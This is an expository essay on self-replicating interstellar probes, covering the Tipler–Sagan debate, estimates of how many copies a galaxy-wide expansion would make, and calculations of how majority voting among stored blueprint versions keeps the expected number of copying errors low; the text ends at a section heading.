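# Copy numbers, error rates and evolution in galaxy-wide populations of self-replicating probes

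## Self-replicating probes and the claim that any error rate is enough

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star and uses local material to build working copies of itself, which then leave for other stars. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the 1940s how a machine could reproduce itself. According to *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026), von Neumann did not have spacecraft in mind, and Arthur Burks published the theory in 1966, after von Neumann's death. Nobody has built such a probe. The engineer Alex Ellery is developing a self-replicating machine for use on the Moon. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) reported 3D-printed electric motors but no printed computing devices yet.

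Self-replicating probes are attractive because a civilization would have to build only the first few. The probes would make the rest from material in each new planetary system, so the civilization could visit every star without building every probe at home.

Each probe carries a blueprint, a stored digital description that it uses to build copies and passes on to them. Von Neumann's scheme uses this description twice. A constructor follows it as instructions and assembles the specified parts. A copier duplicates it symbol by symbol, without carrying out its instructions, and places the duplicate in the new machine. To replicate, a probe would stop in a new star system, mine and refine local material, make parts, assemble a new probe, load the duplicate blueprint into its memory and launch it. A copying event is the production of one new replicator together with its blueprint.

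This double use determines which errors pass down the generations. If one number in the blueprint changes so that a fuel valve comes out slightly too wide, every probe built from that blueprint has the wide valve and inherits the changed number to pass on. But if a worn tool cuts a single valve too wide, the probe's blueprint is still correct, and its own copies come out as designed.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, describes a possible exception. Chris Phoenix warned that a construction error in a robot arm might make the arms it builds likely to have the same error, even though the blueprint is unchanged. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked Freitas and Merkle about the same problem, and compared it to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold without any change in DNA. Neither gives an example of a machine in which this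 has happened. A check on the stored file would not find such a fault, because the fault never passes through the file.

### Tipler, Sagan and Newman

Self-replicating probes entered the scientific literature as part of an argument about whether extraterrestrials exist. In 1975 Michael Hart calculated that a civilization sending out ships at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Galaxy in as little as 650,000 years, which is very short compared with the age of the stars. The physicist Frank Tipler added von Neumann's self-replicating machines to the argument in his 1980 paper "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist". Tipler argued that if anyone had ever launched such probes, they would have reached the solar system by now. Since they are not here, he concluded that nobody has launched them, most likely because nobody else exists. He was still making the argument in *Intelligent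 Life in Cosmology* (2007). Later writers agree that the expansion would be fast but disagree about how fast. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) collects estimates from 4 million to 300 million years.

*Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of readers' letters with a reply from Tipler in the March 1982 issue of Physics Today, outlined his probe. It would have a payload of about a thousand tons and travel at about 30 kilometres per second, then stop in the outer part of a planetary system and build copies of itself from asteroids and comets.

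The same letters contain early versions of the claim that mutation is unavoidable. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that the machines will mutate as life does, because "no template can assure certain fidelity in reproduction" and because cosmic rays would steadily alter them in flight. Altered probes might compete with their makers for raw materials, or return home malfunctioning and destroy the biosphere. Benford concluded that a wise society would keep any such probes within a few hundred parsecs (perhaps a thousand light-years) of home.

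Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj predicted a different outcome. They wrote that the code that lets a probe recognize its own kind would sooner or later break down, and that some probes would then cannibalize others as a convenient source of refined material. They argued from thermodynamics that a system that repaired itself without any fault would need infinite energy. Even if this is true, it shows only that the fault rate is above zero. The Nadjs partly recognized this, since just before this argument they wrote that the only real question was how long the breakdown would take. If it takes far longer than the expansion lasts, the cannibalism they predicted will not happen during the expansion.

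In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman made this danger the basis of a full reply to Tipler, "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence". According to Wiley, they feared that a mutation might lead probes to wipe out their makers' home world, or to reproduce without limit and convert the matter of the Galaxy into more probes. They argued that no prudent civilization would take that risk, so the absence of probes is not evidence that there are no civilizations. *Science Fiction and the Probe* (Centauri Dreams, 2012) points out that they also assumed a much higher rate of replication than Tipler had.

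Sagan and Newman argue that civilizations would choose not to build self-replicating probes, and their argument does not depend on disaster being certain. A builder who saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the Galaxy might well refuse. The weak point is that every civilization has to refuse. A single one that is reckless, or merely confident in its engineers, is enough to bring Tipler's problem back.

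Wiley notes that Tipler's 1980 paper had dealt with mutation before Sagan and Newman raised it. Tipler conceded that probes might mutate and behave in ways nobody intended, but pointed out that engineers, unlike natural selection, can plan ahead and build in restrictions so deep that a mutated probe would never start working. Wiley thinks a simple checksum might be enough. This is a short number computed from the blueprint, and it comes out different if the blueprint has changed. As evidence that high fidelity is achievable, Wiley offers ordinary computer memory, where every bit leaks charge and needs refreshing thousands of times a second, yet undetected or uncorrected errors are "negligible", though Wiley gives no figure. The comparison is a fair reply to the view that machines must copy as sloppily as organisms do, but it leaves open whether the error rate would be low enough for a galaxy-wide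 population of probes.

Ellery also proposes error correction. His earlier work with Guszti Eiben considered two safeguards for self-replicating machines. One was to make the machines depend on a central depot for some essential ingredient, which is of no use when they are light-years away. The other was to protect the blueprint with error-detecting and error-correcting codes, and Ellery judges that only this would suit an interstellar probe.

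In a letter published in The New York Review of Books in December 1986, Tipler also objected on moral grounds to Sagan's view that an advanced civilization would stop intelligent machines from spreading. He argued that an intelligent machine would be a person, and that nobody may restrict a person's reproduction because of what that person is made of. This argument is in tension with the 1980 proposal to make mutated offspring stillborn, since probes intelligent enough to have such rights might also object to that.

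The debate between Sagan and Tipler faded before anyone settled it, and a 2022 editorial, *The prospect of von neumann probes*, calls it almost forgotten. It has revived a little since. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a preprint in which the astronomer David Kipping extends Hart's and Tipler's reasoning from one galaxy to the whole universe. Kipping deliberately leaves mutation out of the model to keep the baseline simple. The article still repeats in passing the old worry that, over aeons, gradual programming errors may lead some probes to produce destructive offspring.

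### Two overstatements

Informal arguments about replicating machines tend to take one of two extreme positions. One is that any chance of mutation above zero tends to be enough to start evolution. The other is that error-correcting codes reduce the chance to zero, so evolution cannot begin. Benford's letter leans towards the first position. A reader commenting under the 2012 Centauri Dreams article clearly took the second, arguing that because machines can store and transmit information without error, "mutation can be entirely eliminated as a factor".

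A person can hold both positions. One is that probes will evolve if their copying error rate is above zero, and the other is that the rate is zero. In both, whether the probes evolve depends on whether the rate is zero.

The claim that any error rate above zero is enough is true if copying never ends, because a fixed chance of error per copy will eventually produce an error. But a galaxy has a limited number of destinations, so the copying stops once the probes have filled it, unless they go on replicating afterwards. If, for illustration, one copy in 10<sup>30</sup> goes wrong and the expansion makes a million copies, the chance of even one error is about 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>, which is negligible.

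The claim that codes bring the rate to zero fails for a different reason. An error-correcting code adds redundant symbols to a message so that a reader can reconstruct the original from a damaged copy. The simplest one stores every bit three times and takes the majority value. If each stored bit flips independently with probability p, the result is wrong only when at least two of the three have flipped, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. For a p of one in a million, that is about three in a trillion, much lower than p but not zero. Better codes achieve far lower error rates with less redundancy, but every code fails beyond some amount of damage, and random damage has some chance of exceeding it. A code also protects only the data it encodes, so it does nothing about Phoenix's robot arm or a flaw in the program that does the checking.

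So the rate is positive, and what matters is its size in relation to everything else.

### Three claims under one name

"The probes will evolve" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often move from one to another without noticing:

- At least one uncorrected error occurs somewhere in the expansion.
- At least one viable variant arises and spreads. A viable variant is an altered probe that still replicates and passes the alteration on.
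- Cumulative selection follows: repeated rounds of variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, each building on the last. This is evolution in the full sense.

An error can occur without producing a viable variant. If it damages the part of the blueprint that describes the engine, the new probe may never leave the system where it was built. Some recent papers argue that self-replicating probes must fail after a certain number of generations, and so would explore only a small volume of space. This is as bold as the opposing claim that they must evolve, and Ashworth (2022) disputes it in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*.

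A viable variant can also spread without cumulative selection. If a probe lost the instruction to stop after a set number of copies, and its descendants copied the altered blueprint perfectly, they could still do all the damage that Sagan and Newman feared. Showing that evolution in the full sense is unlikely would therefore not remove the danger.

Other arguments do need more. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand proposed in 2005 that mutant probes would prey on the others and slow the expansion. Wiley describes a longer version of their argument, in which a food web of probes would form. One mutation might conceivably make a predator, but a food web needs many further changes, each in a lineage that is already different.

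Perry Metzger states the full claim most boldly. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes at the head of *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, he says that getting rid of Darwinian evolution is "like trying to get rid of gravitation", because selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics. But selection also needs differences to act on. Freitas and Merkle, following earlier theorists, note that replicators which multiply and inherit but never vary cannot evolve by natural selection, however hard they compete.

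### The chain of factors

Getting from a single miscopied blueprint to an evolving population takes several steps, and each one can be given a size.

The expansion involves N copying events in total. The residual error rate, μ, is the probability that a copy carries a heritable error which all checks have missed, so the whole expansion produces Nμ uncorrected errors on average. The viable fraction, v, is the share of those errors that produce viable variants, so Nμv viable variants arise on average.

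Another factor is how far a variant spreads, which depends on when and where it arises. A variant that arises early, on the edge of the expansion with empty systems ahead of it, may have an enormous number of descendants, while the same variant in one of the last systems to be settled may have none. The last factor is whether a lineage that has varied once varies again, in ways that affect how well its members reproduce, often enough for the changes to build on one another.

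Most of the old dispute is about factors in this chain. Benford and the Nadjs argued that μ is above zero. Wiley's example of computer memory and Ellery's codes are reasons to think it is small. Tipler's stillborn mutants would lower v. The faster replication that Sagan and Newman assumed affects how quickly N grows. Chyba and Hand's predators have to spread before they can slow anything. Metzger remarked on repetition, taking all the earlier factors for granted.

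## How many copies an expansion makes

Estimates of N, the total number of copying events in an expansion, can differ by more than 70 powers of ten, mostly because they assume different things about what probes do when they arrive. A probe that looks around and sends on a few copies adds almost nothing to N, while one that turns every planet it finds into more probes adds an enormous amount. Uncertainty about the Galaxy contributes very little to the range, since astronomers know the number of stars to within a factor of a few.

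### One probe per star

The lowest useful estimate assumes one probe per star in the Galaxy. Wiley uses it in a comparison with cancer and gets about 100 billion (10<sup>11</sup>) copying events, give or take a factor of ten. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how a civilization could spread between galaxies, puts the number of stars in the Milky Way at 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>.

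Some stars will be useless to a probe because they formed from gas with too few heavy elements to make planets or asteroids, but excluding them hardly changes the total. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, takes a tenth of the Sun's share of heavy elements as the minimum and argues that the vast majority of stars in much of the Galaxy's disk have planetary bodies that a probe could mine.

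These figures are for a single expansion. Wiley also estimates how many probes would be in the solar system now if many civilizations had launched them, by multiplying the number of societies, the share that build probes, the number of missions each one sends and the fraction of the Galaxy each mission reaches. The result is between 100 and 10<sup>11</sup> probes, which Wiley calls absurd and takes as a measure of how serious Tipler's problem is. Probes from different civilizations would have unrelated blueprints, so each expansion has its own N.

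A civilization might also send probes to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched now at 99% of the speed of light could reach 4.13 × 10<sup>9</sup> galaxies. If each has as many stars as the Milky Way, then:

4.13 × 10<sup>9</sup> galaxies × 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> stars per galaxy ≈ 10<sup>21</sup> stars

The assumption about stars per galaxy looks reasonable. Armstrong and Sandberg use totals of 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> stars and 1.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> bright galaxies for the visible universe, or about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> stars per galaxy. Speed makes more difference, since the probes could reach about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> stars at 80% of the speed of light but only about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> at 50%.

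### Why the reachable universe is finite

Probes can reach only a limited number of galaxies because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. With the values Armstrong and Sandberg use, the distances between widely separated galaxies will eventually double about every 11 billion years.

Imagine a map that stretches along with the universe, so that each galaxy stays at the same point on it. A beam of light crosses some distance on the map during one doubling period. In the next period it crosses only half as much, because the map has stretched to twice the size and the beam is no faster. If the first distance is 1, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2, so neither light nor any slower traveller can ever reach galaxies beyond that distance.

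A probe cannot reach as far as light because it starts out slower and loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes, since more distant galaxies are receding faster. Armstrong and Sandberg solved the equations of motion numerically and found maximum distances, as measured today, of about 4 billion light-years for a probe launched at 50% of the speed of light, 7.6 billion at 80% and 13.3 billion at 99%. The number of galaxies within reach increases with the cube of the distance, so probes launched at 99% of the speed of light can reach about 36 times as many galaxies as those launched at 50%.

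Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, a civilization loses the chance to reach roughly one galaxy for each year it delays. That is too few to change the order of magnitude of N unless it waits billions of years. If the expansion were not accelerating, probes that refuelled and relaunched at each stop could keep reaching new galaxies forever, and N would have no limit even at one probe per star.

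### Spare probes

Not every probe will arrive. At 99% of the speed of light, a dust grain of about 1.5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> kilograms would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that any heavier grain would destroy it. The average number of fatal collisions on a voyage is the distance multiplied by the probe's cross-section and by the density of these heavier grains. For a probe with a cross-section of one square centimetre travelling to the farthest galaxies, that average is about 3.4, so the chance of hitting none of them is e<sup>−3.4</sup>, or about 1 in 31.

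Armstrong and Sandberg round this up to 40 probes per galaxy "to guarantee that one arrives". That number doesn't guarantee arrival at the farthest galaxies, about a quarter of which would get none. Most galaxies are nearer, as Armstrong and Sandberg point out, so 40 is more than enough on average. A civilization would need about 140 probes per galaxy for a 99% chance of reaching a galaxy at the edge, and it might send 1,000 if it also expected many to fail at navigation or braking.

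Sending spare probes to each galaxy barely changes N. Forty probes for each of 4.13 × 10<sup>9</sup> galaxies is 1.65 × 10<sup>11</sup>, and 1,000 for each is about 4 × 10<sup>12</sup>. Both are negligible beside the 10<sup>21</sup> probes needed to supply one for every star. Spares matter only if every star gets them. A thousand per star would raise the total to about 10<sup>14</sup> for the Galaxy and 10<sup>24</sup> for the reachable universe. Probes lost on the way still count towards N, although they cannot pass on errors in their blueprints.

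### Copies made inside each system

Counting one probe per star also assumes that a probe builds no replicators except the ones it launches, but it might need many more. Armstrong and Sandberg's model replicator weighs 30 grams, including its artificial intelligence and manipulator arms. They arrive at that mass partly by comparison with an acorn, which weighs about a gram and builds an oak tree. Before a 30-gram machine can fuel and launch a starship, it has to build mines, power stations, factories and a launcher.

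All this adds to N only if the new machines are replicators, which mirrors and furnaces are not. Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme for taking Mercury apart shows how much growth is possible without replicators, since none of its solar collectors needs to carry a blueprint. The scheme starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. These power machinery that throws rock into orbit, where factories turn it into solar collectors that beam energy back to speed up the mining. The power grows exponentially, and the planet is gone in 31 years.

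But the factories would have to multiply too, and an easy way to get more of them is to let replicators copy themselves. If a probe made a million replicators in each system, N would be about 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> for the Galaxy and 10<sup>27</sup> for the reachable universe. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan turns half of Mercury into collectors. If every system had such a planet and the probes turned half of it into 30-gram replicators instead, each system would have 5.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> replicators and the Galaxy about 10<sup>36</sup>.

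### The limit set by mass

To find how many replicators could exist at once, suppose they turn all the matter in the stars into copies of themselves. If every star had the mass of the Sun, 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> kilograms, the Galaxy's stars would have a total mass of 5 × 10<sup>41</sup> kilograms. This total is somewhat too high, since most stars are lighter than the Sun.

Dividing by the mass of one replicator gives the limit. Armstrong and Sandberg discuss three masses, none of which includes the rocket:

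- Robert Freitas's 1980 design for a fusion-powered probe has a replicator of 500 tonnes, which they take as a reasonable upper bound. The Galaxy's stars would make 10<sup>36</sup> of these.
- Their own 30-gram model would allow 2 × 10<sup>43</sup>.
- A molecular assembler that Freitas and Ralph Merkle designed, at 3.91 × 10<sup>−18</sup> kilograms, would allow 10<sup>59</sup>. Armstrong and Sandberg use it only as a lower bound on mass, because nobody knows of an engineering path to such a machine.

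For the reachable universe, multiply each number by 4.13 × 10<sup>9</sup>. The highest comes to about 5 × 10<sup>68</sup>.

The actual number of probes would be far lower. Replicators need elements other than hydrogen and helium, which make up only about 2% of the Sun's mass. Lifting the Sun's matter out of its gravity to extract them would take the Sun's entire energy output for tens of millions of years. A civilization that used only half a Mercury in each system would have less than a ten-millionth of the total mass available. It is also hard to see why anyone would want this many probes if the purpose is to explore the Galaxy, since making them would consume what they were meant to explore.

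The smallest assembler also has no room for a probe's blueprint. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the data for the replicator's intelligence and its blueprints would take up no more than a few grams, but that is about 10<sup>15</sup> times the mass of the assembler. If the whole assembler were memory, packed as densely as DNA, it would hold less than half a megabyte. It would probably have to take its instructions from outside, so making another one would hardly count as a copying event. The figures of 10<sup>59</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>68</sup> are certainly too high and are useful only as upper bounds.

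### The figure of 10<sup>47</sup>

Ellery describes an argument that self-replicating probes would multiply to about 10<sup>47</sup> within 150 generations, over roughly a million years, consuming the Galaxy and then cannibalizing each other. Ellery credits the figure to Sagan and Newman's 1983 paper but rejects the argument, arguing that biological extinctions show that replication can stop.

If the population doubles in each generation, 150 generations give 1.4 × 10<sup>45</sup> probes, about 70 times fewer than the total of 10<sup>47</sup>. This discrepancy is minor, since six or seven more doublings would remove it.

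The mass required is a much bigger problem. If 10<sup>47</sup> probes shared all the matter in the Galaxy's stars, each would weigh about 5 milligrams. At 500 tonnes each, they would need about 25 times the mass of all the stars in the reachable universe. A doubling population of 500-tonne probes would use up the matter in the Galaxy's stars in its 120th generation, and one of 30-gram probes in its 144th. The fast replication that Sagan and Newman assumed would only use it up sooner. So 10<sup>47</sup> is not a usable estimate for thousand-ton probes like Tipler's.

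### Replacement

Mass limits how many replicators can exist at one time, but it does not limit N in the same way. A probe can scrap an old machine and build a new one from the same atoms, and each rebuild is another copying event.

Machines wear out, so probes will probably need some replacement to keep working after they arrive. Suppose every star in the Galaxy has one probe, and each probe builds its own successor every thousand years for ten billion years. Ten million rebuilds at each of 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> stars makes 2.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> copying events. Filling the Galaxy takes only 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>, so nearly all of the copying happens after the expansion is over. The same assumptions give about 10<sup>28</sup> copying events for the reachable universe.

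An extreme case would be rebuilding all 5 × 10<sup>68</sup> of the smallest assemblers every day for 10<sup>14</sup> years, roughly how long the last ordinary stars will shine. That is 3.65 × 10<sup>16</sup> days, so N is about 2 × 10<sup>85</sup>.

There is not enough energy for this. Converting all the stellar matter in the reachable universe into energy would yield about 2 × 10<sup>68</sup> joules, or 10<sup>−17</sup> joules per copy. That is the energy of about 17 carbon–carbon bonds, while the assembler has roughly 200 million atoms. Each rebuild would have to recover almost all the energy it used, and the conversion would also destroy the matter the assemblers are made of. 10<sup>85</sup> is therefore a safe upper bound on N for any expansion.

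### Lineage depth

N is the number of copying events in the whole expansion. A probe can inherit errors only from its own ancestors, and the number of those ancestors is its lineage depth, d. An expansion with a very large N can have a small d, and d affects what share of the probes end up altered.

The number of probes and the number of generations are related through the fan-out, f, which is the number of new destinations to which one settled site sends probes. If every site has the same fan-out, generation d contains f<sup>d</sup> probes, so reaching N probes takes about log N / log f generations. With a fan-out of two, 10<sup>11</sup> copies take 37 generations. With three, they take 24. Ellery's *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate* also gives 24 generations, with the probes colonizing the Galaxy in about a million years. With a fan-out of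 1,000, it takes four generations to make 10<sup>11</sup> copies.

Centauri Dreams describes a model of this kind by the physicist Gregory Matloff, in which probes save effort by waiting for another star to come close. Data from the Gaia space observatory suggest that a Sun-like star passes within a light-year of the Sun about every half million years. If each occupied system settles one new system in that time, there are two after 500,000 years and 68.7 billion after 18 million years, which is 36 doublings. Lineage depth varies among the probes in Matloff's model because the old systems stay occupied and keep sending out probes. The longest line of descent has 36 copying events, and the average has 18.

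Doubling cannot continue for 37 generations if the probes travel only short distances. Thirty-seven hops of five light-years would take a probe at most 185 light-years from home, and only about a hundred thousand stars lie within that distance of the Sun. Well before the 37th generation, every star within reach of most probes would already be settled. Matloff allows that some close encounters will be repeats. A great many probably would be, because stars drift past each other at tens of kilometres a second, and at 30 kilometres a second they move only about 1,800 light-years relative to one another in 18 million years.

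With short hops, then, lineage depth depends on distance. Tipler's plan, as quoted in Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes*, was for each probe to launch its copies "at the stars nearest the target star" and for those copies to do the same until they had covered the Galaxy. Hart's crossing time of 650,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light corresponds to 65,000 light-years, or 13,000 hops of five light-years, or about 3,000 hops of twenty. Probes at the far side of the Galaxy would therefore have thousands of ancestors, even though N is still only about 10<sup>11</sup>. Replication would also lengthen the crossing. Freitas's probe needs 500 years to replicate, so with hops of ten light-years, replication would add 3.25 million years in total, five times the travel time.

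### Armstrong and Sandberg's high-fan-out plan

Armstrong and Sandberg avoid the long chain of hops by launching almost everything from one place. In their plan, a civilization takes Mercury apart and builds a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. They assume the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power. That power drives fixed launchers, such as long rows of magnetic coils, which put half of the energy they receive into the probes' motion. Fixed launchers are much more efficient than rockets because a rocket has to accelerate its own fuel.

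The probes need rockets to slow down. With a 30-gram replicator on board, a probe weighs 5 kilograms if it brakes with antimatter from 99% of the speed of light, 15 tonnes if it brakes by nuclear fusion from 80%, and 35 tonnes if it brakes by nuclear fission from 50%. Dust is much less dangerous at the two lower speeds, so two probes per galaxy are enough. The fusion version takes the most energy, which the swarm could supply in six hours, hence the paper's title, "Eternity in six hours". If the replicators weighed 500 tonnes, supplying the energy for the fusion version would take 11,400 years.

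When a replicator reaches its galaxy, it finds a star with planets, builds another swarm and launches probes at all the other stars at almost the same time. A few extra stops may help, since our Galaxy blocks some directions and contains much more dust than the space between galaxies. Even so, Armstrong and Sandberg's plan takes only two or three stages to reach every reachable star, and they expect so few stages to leave little opportunity for evolution.

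The lineage depth, however, may be much greater than the two or three voyages. A replicator that arrives alone in a galaxy has to produce about 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> probes. If it does this by doubling, with every new machine building the next from its own copy of the blueprint, it needs 38 generations. Producing the 165 billion antimatter probes at home takes another 38, so the lineage depth over two stages is about 76. To keep it at two or three, every machine at a launch site and every probe that leaves would have to take its blueprint from a single stored master. The builders can choose to do this, but high fan-out alone does not ensure it.

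The same choice matters even more for replacement. If each probe copies its blueprint from the one it replaces, rebuilding every thousand years for ten billion years adds ten million copying events to each line of descent, far more than travel adds even with the shortest hops. If the builders keep a master file at each star and use it every time, replacement adds almost nothing to d.

The table lists N and d for each scenario. Where it gives two values of d, the lower assumes a stored master at each site and the higher assumes machines copy from each other. The depths for scenarios in which stars are turned into replicators assume steady doubling.

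| Scenario | N | d |
|---|---|---|
| One probe per star in the Galaxy, short hops | 10<sup>11</sup> | 3,000 to 13,000 at the far side |
| One probe per star in the Galaxy, doubling over long distances | 10<sup>11</sup> | 37 |
| One probe per star in the Galaxy, high fan-out | 10<sup>11</sup> | 2 to 3, or about 38 |
| One probe per star in the Galaxy, with 1,000 spares for each | 10<sup>14</sup> | as in the three rows above |
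| A million replicators in every system in the Galaxy | 10<sup>17</sup> | up to 20 more at each stop |
| One probe per star in the Galaxy, rebuilt every 1,000 years for 10 billion years | 10<sup>18</sup> | almost no increase, or about 10<sup>7</sup> |
| One probe per star in the reachable universe, high fan-out | 10<sup>21</sup> | 2 to 3, or about 76 |
| All the Galaxy's stars turned into 500-tonne replicators | 10<sup>36</sup> | 120 |
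| All the Galaxy's stars turned into 30-gram replicators | 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> | 144 |
| All the Galaxy's stars turned into the smallest assemblers | 10<sup>59</sup> | 197 |
| All the stars in the reachable universe turned into the smallest assemblers | 5 × 10<sup>68</sup> | 229 |
| The same assemblers, rebuilt daily for 10<sup>14</sup> years | 10<sup>85</sup> | up to 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> |

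## When the expected number of errors reaches one

The average number of uncorrected errors in an expansion is called the expected number of errors, λ:

λ = Nμ

With 10<sup>11</sup> copies and a residual error rate of one in a trillion, the expected number of errors, λ, is 0.1, so about one such expansion in ten would have an error.

The exact chance takes one more step. A single copy escapes error with probability 1 − μ. If errors are independent, all N copies escape with probability (1 − μ)<sup>N</sup>, which for small μ is almost exactly e<sup>−λ</sup>. The chance of at least one error is therefore

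1 − e<sup>−λ</sup>

When λ is small, the chance of at least one error is nearly equal to λ, so a λ of 0.01 means a 1% chance. The chance is 63% at λ = 1 and 95% at λ = 3, and at λ = 10 only one expansion in 22,000 would have no errors. An expansion will probably have no errors if μ is well below 1/N, the rate at which λ = 1, and will almost certainly have some if μ is well above it.

The table gives λ for five values of N, from one probe per star in the Galaxy up to the upper bound of 10<sup>85</sup>.

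| N | μ = 10<sup>−12</sup> | μ = 10<sup>−20</sup> | μ = 10<sup>−30</sup> | μ = 10<sup>−75</sup> | μ = 10<sup>−90</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>11</sup> | 0.1 | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 10<sup>−19</sup> | 10<sup>−64</sup> | 10<sup>−79</sup> |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> | 0.01 | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 10<sup>−57</sup> | 10<sup>−72</sup> |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10 | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 10<sup>−54</sup> | 10<sup>−69</sup> |
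| 5 × 10<sup>68</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>56</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>48</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−22</sup> |
| 10<sup>85</sup> | 10<sup>73</sup> | 10<sup>65</sup> | 10<sup>55</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>−5</sup> |

Whether an error rate of 10<sup>−20</sup> per copy is low enough depends on N, the total number of copies made. At that rate, the chance of any error is one in a billion while probes fill the Galaxy, and 1% if they then rebuild themselves every thousand years for ten billion years. If they go on to every reachable star, about ten errors are expected.

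Errors in different copies may not be independent, since one faulty machine might spoil a thousand copies in a row. The expected number of errors, λ, is still Nμ, but the chance of at least one error is usually lower than the formula gives because the errors come in clusters. That chance can never be higher than λ.

*nature abhors an immutable replicator usually*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that even a very small mutation rate will tend to rise over time towards some stable optimum. But selection can raise the rate only after a mutation that increases it has occurred. If λ is a billionth, such a mutation will probably never occur.

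### Voting among stored versions

Suppose, for illustration, that a blueprint has 10<sup>12</sup> bits (125 gigabytes) and that each bit has a 10<sup>−15</sup> chance of being miscopied each time the blueprint is copied. An unprotected copy then has 10<sup>−3</sup> errors on average, so about one copy in a thousand is faulty. Putting one probe at every star in the Galaxy would produce 10<sup>8</sup> errors, so mutations are almost certain without protection.

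Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, call a bit error rate of 10<sup>−15</sup> desirable for self-replicating machines on the Moon. They multiply it by a maximum population of a million machines and get 10<sup>−9</sup>, a rate they describe as routinely achievable in space systems. This is the chance that a given bit is wrong somewhere in the population. They mention that the rate has to depend on the size of the blueprint. If the blueprint had 10<sup>12</sup> bits, the million machines would have about a thousand errors between them.

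Suppose each probe stores three versions of its blueprint. When it builds a copy, it takes a majority vote on each bit and writes three fresh versions into the new probe. If p is the chance that one version has a bit wrong, the vote on that bit is wrong with a probability of about 3p², which here is 3 × 10<sup>−30</sup>. For 10<sup>12</sup> bits, this gives a μ of 3 × 10<sup>−18</sup>. Over 10<sup>11</sup> copies, the expected number of errors, λ, is then 3 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, compared with a hundred million when each probe stores only one version.

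The same calculation works for any odd number of versions, r. A wrong result takes k = (r + 1)/2 failures at the same bit. The number of ways to choose which k versions fail is the binomial coefficient C(r, k), so

μ ≈ 10<sup>12</sup> × C(r, k) × (10<sup>−15</sup>)<sup>k</sup>

Cases where more than k versions fail are so much rarer that they make no difference to the result.

| Versions stored, r | Failures needed, k | Ways to choose them, C(r, k) | μ | N at which λ reaches one |
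|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>3</sup> |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 × 10<sup>−18</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 10<sup>−32</sup> | 10<sup>32</sup> |
| 7 | 4 | 35 | 3.5 × 10<sup>−47</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>46</sup> |
| 9 | 5 | 126 | 1.3 × 10<sup>−61</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>60</sup> |
| 11 | 6 | 462 | 4.6 × 10<sup>−76</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>75</sup> |
| 13 | 7 | 1,716 | 1.7 × 10<sup>−90</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>89</sup> |

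Five versions are more than enough for one probe at each of 10<sup>21</sup> reachable stars, with a λ of 10<sup>−11</sup>. Eleven versions are enough for 5 × 10<sup>68</sup> copies, with a λ of about 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, and thirteen are enough for 10<sup>85</sup> copies, with a λ of about 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>.

So few versions are enough because each extra pair requires one more simultaneous failure, which multiplies μ by 10<sup>−15</sup>. The number of ways to choose the failures also increases, but never by more than a factor of four, so two more versions allow N to be at least 2.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> times as large. The number of versions needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of N. Going from 10<sup>11</sup> copies to 10<sup>85</sup> takes ten more versions.

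The conclusion depends little on the raw error rate. If that rate were 10<sup>−6</sup> per bit, a billion times worse, an unprotected copy would have a million errors. Even then, 35 versions would keep λ at about 0.05 for 10<sup>85</sup> copies.

The probes have to vote every time they copy. Suppose instead that each probe copied its three versions without comparing them, and that only the last probe in each line voted. After 13,000 short hops across the Galaxy, each bit in each version would have a 1.3 × 10<sup>−11</sup> chance of being wrong. Among 10<sup>11</sup> probes at that depth, about 50 would get a wrong bit from the vote, compared with 3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> if every generation had voted.

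Data also decays between copying events. *Keeping Bits Safe*, an article about long-term storage, notes that the risk increases with both the amount of data and the storage time. A probe can reduce this risk by also voting during the flight. If errors build up steadily and the probe votes m times instead of once, each version accumulates 1/m as many errors before each vote. The chance that two versions fail together at any one vote falls by a factor of m<sup>2</sup>, but there are m times as many votes, so μ falls by a factor of m.

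### What the protection costs

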